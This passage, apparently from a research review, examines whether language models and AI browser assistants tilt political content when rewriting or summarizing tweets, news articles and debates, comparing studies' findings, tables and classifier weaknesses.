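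The researchers checked the measure by telling Gemma 3 12B that it supported conservative or liberal views. The shifts changed as expected, and conservative instructions weakened and even reversed the shift in favor of abortion. So the score responds to political instructions, but this doesn't show that politics caused the shifts under the ordinary prompt.

### Which topics flipped most

Tsirtsis and colleagues plot the size of the shifts by topic instead of listing them, but list how often a rewrite changed sides. The table compares Gemma 3 12B with GPT-5.6 Luna on ten of the topics. The first six rows are improved tweets, and the last four are posts drafted from single sentences.

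| Topic | Gemma: in favor to against | Gemma: against to in favor | Luna: in favor to against | Luna: against to in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 1.69% | 16.64% | 0.89% | 5.64% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.41% | 56.67% | 0.64% | 14.87% |
| Feminism | 0.42% | 60.78% | 0.92% | 18.80% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.74% | 11.69% | 0.54% | 2.32% |
| Donald Trump | 7.92% | 7.73% | 2.73% | 3.62% |
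| Atheism | 19.26% | 1.29% | 1.54% | 3.58% |
| Gun control | 0.18% | 31.58% | 0.55% | 20.82% |
| Minimum wage | 1.78% | 10.18% | 1.23% | 8.15% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.53% | 27.25% | 1.60% | 10.80% |
| Death penalty | 21.75% | 0.33% | 11.15% | 1.58% |

The abortion figures of 1.69% and 16.64% are thus for Gemma 3 12B on tweets. When the same model drafted posts from single sentences about abortion, 43.52% of the "against" texts flipped.

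On abortion, feminism, gun control and the death penalty, most flips moved toward the position that the left usually takes. The flips on nuclear energy fit that pattern poorly, and sentences for and against Trump flipped about equally often in Gemma's rewrites. Luna flipped sentences much less often than Gemma on most topics, though about one in five of the posts it wrote from "against" sentences on gun control still changed sides.

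Some of these flips must be classifier errors. The classifiers correctly identified the stance of about 87% of human-written tweets overall, but only 82% of those about feminism. They were also weak on the less common stance toward climate change, which makes Gemma's 57% especially uncertain. The researchers used only originals that the classifiers had labeled correctly. They couldn't apply the same filter to the rewrites, so a classifier error on a rewrite could appear as a flip.

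Other flips are clearly real. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a tweet tagged #AbortionIsMurder as praise for a strong woman, tagged #ProChoice. A sarcastic tweet that pretended to be alarmed by melting ice and called climate change a hoax became a sincere warning. Sarcasm is also common in public comments, so an experimenter should include some sarcastic statements from each side.

### What excluding the flips does

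The main analysis excludes every rewrite that reversed the original post's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts them. That makes sense for a writing tool, but an official reading a summary usually can't tell when it reverses the commenter's position.

Leaving out flips generally makes the average shift smaller, because flips are large changes that mostly go in the same direction as the average shift. Suppose 100 posts against abortion all start at 0.20. After rewriting, 83 score 0.25 and 17 flip to 0.80. The average shift is 0.05 without the flips and 0.14 with them. If flips are equally common and equally large in both directions, as they might be for Trump, leaving them out makes little difference to the average.

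The researchers repeated the analysis with the flips included and reached the same broad conclusions about which way the models shifted posts. Whether to include the flips matters more for estimating the size of the effect.

### Whether human readers notice

A classifier may detect changes that no reader would care about. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this with human readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then edited a version written by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

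The AI versions made writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale and more confident by 7.8. Writers changed only 23% of these versions, so human review offered little protection. In a later study, an instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, but that reduction could be due to chance.

These results support the general claim that rewriting changes how a political opinion comes across. They don't confirm the shift toward one side that Tsirtsis and colleagues found, because the rewrites made both supporters and opponents seem more extreme. Much of the effect also came from conditions where the model had to expand a rating or a few bullet points. The distortion in those conditions averaged about 10 points across 20 ratings, compared with 5 when the model rewrote a full paragraph. Summarizing is more like rewriting a full paragraph,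 since the model has the whole text.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a third pattern, in which heavy AI use shifted essays from supporting or opposing a position to neutral. Rewriting therefore seems to have no single political effect that researchers could expect to find in summaries. The effect depends on the task, and perhaps on how much freedom the writer gives the model.

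### Do a model's opinions predict how it treats other people's?

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether a model's own opinions predict how it treats other people's statements. If opinions did predict this, a quick questionnaire could replace much of a mirrored experiment. The researchers asked models to complete a statement of belief about each topic, scored the answers with the same classifiers, and compared the scores with the average shifts. The correlation was 0.41, so the opinions accounted for about 17% of the variation in the shifts.

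This modest link is uncertain. The comparison covered five models and six topics, but the models behaved so similarly that the 30 data points are much less informative than 30 independent ones. The same classifiers scored both the opinions and the rewrites, so a shared error, such as scoring cheerful prose as support, could create some of the correlation. The clearest exception to the link is atheism, where the models' stated opinions were positive but their rewrites moved posts against it.

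The link is even weaker in Yoo and Shin's results. GPT-4o chose the left-wing statement 98% of the time, more often than any other model, yet its minority contrast was −0.008. Mistral Small split its choices almost evenly but had a small, statistically significant contrast in favor of the left. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.07. With so few models, though, the data are still compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

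GPT-4o's low contrast may be due to the prompt, which requested five articles at once and said they could be for or against the topic. A model that responded with a mixture would look balanced whatever its opinions, and GPT-4o's articles were 49% left-wing, 47% right-wing and only 3% neutral. The choice test also doesn't measure how strong a preference is, because a model that slightly prefers the left-wing statement every time scores the same as one that strongly prefers it.

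*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives better evidence that a model can learn to treat the two sides much more evenly without a comparable change in its political opinions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to respond more evenly to matched requests, such as praise or criticism of Obama and Reagan. Its score for using similar rhetoric on both sides rose from 21% to 62%, where 100% would mean the judge found no difference in any pair. Its policy preferences moved somewhat toward the center but stayed in the same general range. The requests called for opinionated writing, and the score doesn't show which side had been at a disadvantage.

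How a model treats one kind of text may not predict how it treats another. Gemma 3 27B often turned anti-feminist posts into pro-feminist ones, yet Huang and colleagues found that its summaries of balanced news leaned right.

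## Results from balanced collections of tweets, news and debates

Several studies have had models write summaries of political texts, which neither Yoo and Shin nor Tsirtsis and colleagues did. The inputs were existing tweets, articles and speeches rather than mirrored inputs, so a gap between the sides may come from the texts as well as the summarizer. Their results also differ on which side fares better.

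### Tweets about the 2016 election

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, used the election tweets that Dash and colleagues had collected, without the neutral ones. They made 300 sets of 20 tweets. Half of the tweets leaned left in 100 sets, three quarters in another 100 and one quarter in the rest. They summarized the sets with nine versions of GPT-2, BART and T5, which all date from 2019.

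GPT-3.5 then split each summary into single opinions, and a classifier labeled each opinion left or right. The classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on part of the same collection, was right about 92% of the time on tweets outside its training data.

The researchers compared each summary with its input using the second-order statistical parity difference (SPD):

Second-order SPD = [(left share of input − right share of input) − (left share of summary − right share of summary)] / 2

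Suppose 10 of the 20 tweets and 6 of the 10 opinions in the summary lean left. The left's share minus the right's is zero in the input and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the summary, so the score is (0 − 0.2)/2 = −0.10. A negative score means a lean to the left. With only two labels, the formula reduces to the left's share of the input minus its share of the summary, so −0.10 means the left's share rose by ten percentage points.

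The table shows how many points the left gained on evenly split sets, before and after the researchers trained the models to summarize tweets. Standard fine-tuning changes the whole model, while the other methods change much less. Adapter tuning trains small added layers, prefix tuning trains a string of numbers attached to the input, and last-layer tuning changes only the final layer of the part that writes the text.

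| Model | Untrained | Standard | Adapter | Prefix | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base | 2.6 | 25.8 | 5.3 | −5.0 | 4.7 |
| BART Large | 2.4 | 29.0 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.1 | 20.3 | 17.2 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| T5 Small | 4.2 | 18.9 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| T5 Base | 13.9 | 13.0 | −2.8 | 21.5 | 12.9 |
| T5 Large | 1.6 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 49.2 | 8.1 |

Before this training, eight of the nine models leaned left, most of them by less than five points. Standard fine-tuning increased the lean in eight of the nine. Adapter tuning kept the lean near five points for both BART models with almost no loss of quality, but it made T5 Small much worse. When the training examples covered only COVID-19 or only elections, the methods that change less of the model mostly lost their advantage.

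The 49.2 for T5 Large means that 99% of the summary leaned left. The share was also 99% when three quarters of the tweets leaned right. A model that responds so little to its input may be writing much the same text every time, in a style that the classifier labels as left.

On sets with a right-leaning majority, the untrained models gave the right 20 to 35 percentage points less than its share of the tweets. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a lean to the left, but the calculation for a mirrored corpus suggests another cause. BART Base gave the left 63% of the summary when it supplied 75% of the tweets and 48% when it supplied 25%. That is a slant of about 0.05 and a majority effect of about −0.18, so the model mostly shifted its summaries of both kinds of set toward an even split. These figures are approximate because the two kinds of set weren't mirror images of each other. Classifier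 errors also make the shares look closer to even. If the classifier mislabels 8% of the opinions on each side, a true share of 75% appears as 71%.

### The claim about thirteen models

The claim that thirteen language models over-represented left-leaning tweets appears to come from Li and colleagues' work on coverage-based fairness. PromptLayer's *Is Your AI Summarizer Biased?* (2024), a summary of that work by a company that sells prompt-management tools, reports only that most of the thirteen models over-represented certain perspectives, such as left-leaning views in political discussions. The models included GPT models, Llama 2 and Claude 3. PromptLayer gives no effect size, so its account is at most evidence of the direction of the slant.

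Li and colleagues used two measures, and the difference between them matters for detecting slant. Both compare how likely each side's tweets are to support a sentence of the summary.

Equal Coverage scores each summary by the size of the gap between the sides, regardless of which side it favors. Coverage Parity averages each side's advantage or disadvantage across all the summaries. If one summary favors the left and the next favors the right by the same amount, Equal Coverage counts both as unfair, but they cancel out under Coverage Parity. A summarizer that often neglects one side, but not the same side each time, therefore does badly on Equal Coverage and well on Coverage Parity. Only Coverage Parity could reveal a slant, and the experimenter would still have to check the sign of each side's average. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) also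 uses both measures.

### Balanced news and a lean to the right

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues also tested thirteen models, but on news, and most leaned the other way. They grouped 742 articles into 181 events, each with at least one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher. To test for political lean, they used only events with equal numbers of articles from each group. There were fewer than 100 of these, most with just three articles. The prompt asked for a comprehensive summary and did not mention politics.

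A classifier called politicalBiasBERT labeled the summaries. If the summaries had matched the mix of publishers, each label would have applied to about 33% of them.

| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.3% | 7.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
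| Llama 3 3B | 37.4% | 6.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.6% | 5.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

Ten of the thirteen models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning content, though the difference was tiny for some of the Qwen models. The centrist share was below 33% for every model.

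The accuracy of these labels on the summaries is unknown because Huang and colleagues rely on earlier validation of this type of classifier. They suggest that human checks would help show how its errors affect the results. Accuracy may be low, because a sentence in a summary gives the classifier much less information than a full article does.

The comparison also uses labels from two different sources, the publishers for the articles and the classifier for the summaries. If the classifier had labeled the original articles, it might not have found equal thirds there either.

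An invented classifier shows how errors alone could produce the overall pattern:

| True label | Labeled left | Labeled center | Labeled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Center | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Right | 10% | 5% | 85% |

This classifier is fairly good at recognizing partisan text but usually mistakes centrist text for right-leaning. Given a perfectly balanced summary, it would report 37% left, 10% center and 53% right. The averages for the thirteen models are 38%, 11% and 52%, so the typical lean to the right and the small center share could both come from the classifier.

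Errors of this kind can't so easily explain the differences between models. The same classifier found 65.6% right-leaning content in Gemma 3 27B's summaries and 39.4% in Qwen2.5 1.5B's summaries of the same events. The summaries therefore differed, though possibly in writing style rather than politics. To find out, the researchers could run the classifier on the source articles and use human labels to correct for its errors.

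Huang and colleagues link the lack of "center" results to a 2024 study by Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, which found that model-written news summaries often lean toward one side. But Kennedy and colleagues, who used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, reported nearly the opposite. Gemini overused the label "center", and politicalBiasBERT may underuse it.

The other measures in *When Bigger Isn't Better* have no political direction, but some matter to an agency. Summaries kept only about 7% to 10% of the people, places and organizations named in the articles. Prompts designed to reduce bias lowered this share in all three model families, so asking for balance may make summaries less detailed. The prompts had almost no effect on whether summaries preserved the articles' sentiment toward the main people and organizations.

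The prompt that gave step-by-step instructions for covering several viewpoints produced the most consistent results of the four. The researchers also had the largest model in each family pick the fairest of that family's summaries. This helped Llama on one measure, made little difference to Qwen, and made Gemma worse on most measures. Medium-sized models generally did better than the largest ones, so an agency can't assume that a bigger model will be fairer.

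### Summaries in three web browsers

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested browser assistants as people use them. In February and March 2026, they opened 13,777 political news articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and had each browser's built-in assistant summarize every article, which produced 41,331 summaries. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right.

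GPT-5.5 checked every sentence of each summary against its source article. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, and this share varied little with the outlet's politics.

| Browser | Left-leaning outlets | Centrist outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.5% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Comet | 82.9% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
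| Chrome | 77.2% | 75.9% | 76.9% |

None of the differences between outlet groups was statistically significant. Individual outlets varied more, but not by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets had both the highest and lowest averages, 87.0% for *Reason* and 79.0% for Fox News.

This is good evidence that the browsers don't misreport one side's news more than the other's. But the score measures only the accuracy of what a summary includes. A summary that omitted every argument for a tax cut could still score 100%, so the result doesn't show whether the browsers leave out more of one side's content.

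The sample also lacks Breitbart and ZeroHedge, two outlets with largely right-wing audiences. Xia and colleagues dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. The cause may have been technical or a deliberate policy. The accuracy scores don't reflect that readers of those sites got no summaries.

### Whose praise and criticism the browsers softened

Another model, GPT-5.2, labeled each article and summary as negative, neutral or positive toward each party. The table shows how often a summary was closer to neutral than its article.

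| Stance of the article | Articles | All browsers | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |

Praise may be easier to tone down than criticism, which could explain why the browsers softened praise of Republicans (first row) nearly twice as often as criticism of them (last row). It is therefore fairer to compare praise with praise and criticism with criticism. The browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats, by 6.3 percentage points, and criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans, by 10.7 points.

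Both gaps put Republicans at a disadvantage. The gap in praise comes almost entirely from Edge, while the gap in criticism appears in all three browsers.

Xia and colleagues suggest that at least part of the asymmetry comes from the articles. They read 20 articles and their 60 summaries and noticed two patterns. First, writers often conveyed praise through framing, emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily drop, whereas criticism was usually part of the substance. Second, articles critical of Republicans tended to focus on that criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. The labels fit the second pattern, since 27% of the articles critical of Democrats were also favorable to Republicans, but only 14% of those critical of Republicans were also favorable to Democrats.

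The first pattern explains why the browsers soften praise more than criticism, but not why they would treat the parties differently. The second could explain the gap in criticism, but probably only part of it. Suppose the browsers soften criticism at one rate in these mixed articles and at another rate in all other articles, whichever party is the target. To produce the observed 33.3% and 22.6%, they would have to soften the criticism in about 93% of the mixed articles and only 11% of the others. A difference that large is hard to believe, although the labels may miss some articles in which the criticism is a side theme.

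Labeling errors may also account for some of the gap. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled 2% of neutral articles as critical of a given party, those errors would make up about 10% of the articles labeled critical of Democrats but only 4% of the much larger group labeled critical of Republicans. Summaries of the mislabeled articles would usually be neutral, like the articles themselves, and would count as softened. This alone could create a gap of about five points. An error rate of 2% is plausible, since GPT-5.2 matched the human label 92% of the time for Democrats and 82% for Republicans in a check of 100 texts.

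The researchers suspect that Edge has a real bias. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of the articles favorable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favorable to Democrats. It also toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated both groups about equally.

### How mirrored articles could test the explanation

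An experimenter could test whether the articles cause the asymmetry by rewriting each one to be about the other party. Criticism of a Republican governor would become criticism of a Democratic governor and keep the same prominence, whether it fills the article or is only a side remark. As with other rewritten texts, the politicians should be fictional, and half of the originals should be about each party.

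If article structure explains why the browsers soften criticism of Democrats more often, they should soften both versions of an article equally often, and should soften side remarks more than main themes for both parties. If they still soften criticism of Democrats more often when it has the same place in the article, structure can't be the reason.

The browsers summarize live web pages, so the experimenter would have to put the articles on a test site. That would also remove any influence of the outlet's name. When a right-leaning outlet published an ideologically neutral article, the summary leaned right 9% of the time and left 1% of the time. For left-leaning outlets, 6% of the summaries of neutral articles leaned left and almost none leaned right. The outlet's name may have influenced the summaries, or the articles may have had a faint lean that the judge missed. Publishing the same article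 under the names of two invented magazines, one conservative and one progressive, would show which explanation is right.

### Parliamentary debates

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* examined how a speaker's party and place in the speaking order affect summaries of European Parliament debates. Models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate, and they represented speakers from left-of-center parties better than others.

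These two effects are hard to separate because a parliament doesn't assign speaking slots at random. If the largest parties open the debate and smaller ones fill the middle, a summarizer that underrepresents the middle will also underrepresent the smaller parties, whatever their politics. Shuffling the speeches would separate the effects, but some speeches answer earlier ones and would make no sense in a new order. Writing short mirrored speeches that don't refer to each other would be safer.

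### Separate summaries of the left and the right

In a joint summary, giving one side more space leaves less for the other. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* avoids this by having models write a separate one-sentence summary of each side. Its dataset, PoliSum, covers 907 political topics from The Flip Side, a newsletter that presents opposing commentary. Each topic has about five passages from each side, mixed together, and the model must identify which side each passage belongs to.

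The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and scored the summaries with several programs, which gave conflicting results about which side the models summarized better. BLEURT and BERTScore, which compare a summary with one written by a person, gave higher scores to the left for 10 of the 11 models. AlignScore, which checks whether the source passages support the summary, gave higher scores to the right for all 11. For GPT-4o, the left led by 0.9 points on BLEURT, while the right led by 10.8 on AlignScore.

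The researchers suspect that the scoring programs have political biases. In one example, Llama 3.0 70B summarized each side's view of how Attorney General William Barr had handled the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The researchers saw no noticeable errors in either summary, but AlignScore gave the left-wing one 0.8 out of 100 and the right-wing one 94.4. Someone who used only AlignScore would have concluded that the model badly misrepresented the left.

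Six political science students also rated summaries by GPT-4o and two other models. They rated GPT-4o's summaries higher than the human-written ones, which were only about half as long. On individual summaries, the students' stance ratings barely correlated with the automatic stance score. PoliSum is therefore better evidence about the weakness of automatic judges than about slant in the models.

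### Why the directions disagree

The table puts these results beside those from the two studies of matched statements.

| Study | Task | Models | Judge | Measure | Effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Summarize evenly split tweets | Nine versions of GPT-2, BART and T5 | RoBERTa classifier | Points gained by the left | −0.1 to 13.9 untrained; 12.1 to 29.0 after standard fine-tuning | Mostly left |
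| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Summarize balanced news | Thirteen versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | politicalBiasBERT | Right share minus left share | −14.7 to 40.5 points | Right for ten models, left for three |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarize one news article | Chrome, Edge and Comet | GPT-5.2 | Difference in how often summaries soften a stance | 6.3 points for praise; 10.7 for criticism | Against Republicans |
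| PoliSum | Summarize each side separately | Eleven models; effect shown for GPT-4o | BLEURT and AlignScore | Left score minus right score | 0.9 and −10.8 points | Depends on the judge |
| Yoo and Shin | Write news articles from ten opinions | Seven models | GPT-4o | Minority contrast | −0.008 to 0.254 | Left for three models, unclear for four |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Rewrite posts | Nine models; effect shown for Gemma 3 12B on abortion tweets | Five embedding classifiers | Share of posts that changed sides | 16.6% of posts against abortion; 1.7% of posts in favor | Left on abortion, mixed on other topics |

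Some of the disagreement probably comes from the judges, since each study used a different one and none showed that its judge was equally accurate for both sides. The inputs differ too. In the tweet study, "right" describes a tweet's position, while in the balanced news study it describes an article's publisher.

The studies also measured different things, so their results can be opposite for the same summary. Suppose a summary gives four sentences to a conservative article and two to a liberal one, but changes the conservative author's "triumph for Republicans" to "a result that Republicans welcomed". It would be correct to find both that the summary leans right in its share of sentences and that it puts Republicans at a disadvantage by softening the praise.

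The effects should not be averaged into one figure, because they measure different things. Most are in percentage points, but a ten-point gain in space is not the same as a ten-point difference in how often summaries soften praise. Even the two results about shares use different scales, so a ten-point gain on the tweet measure can be a 20-point gap on the news measure. An average would also depend on which models the researchers included, since the four Gemma models alone range from a slight left lean to a 40-point right lean.

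Most of the models are also old. GPT-2, BART and T5 date from 2019. The models in the balanced news study came out between 2024 and March 2025, and the newest in PoliSum is from December 2024. Among the studies of actual summaries, only the browser audit tested products from 2026, and those may have changed since. Rerunning the same articles through the browsers would show whether Edge still softens praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats.
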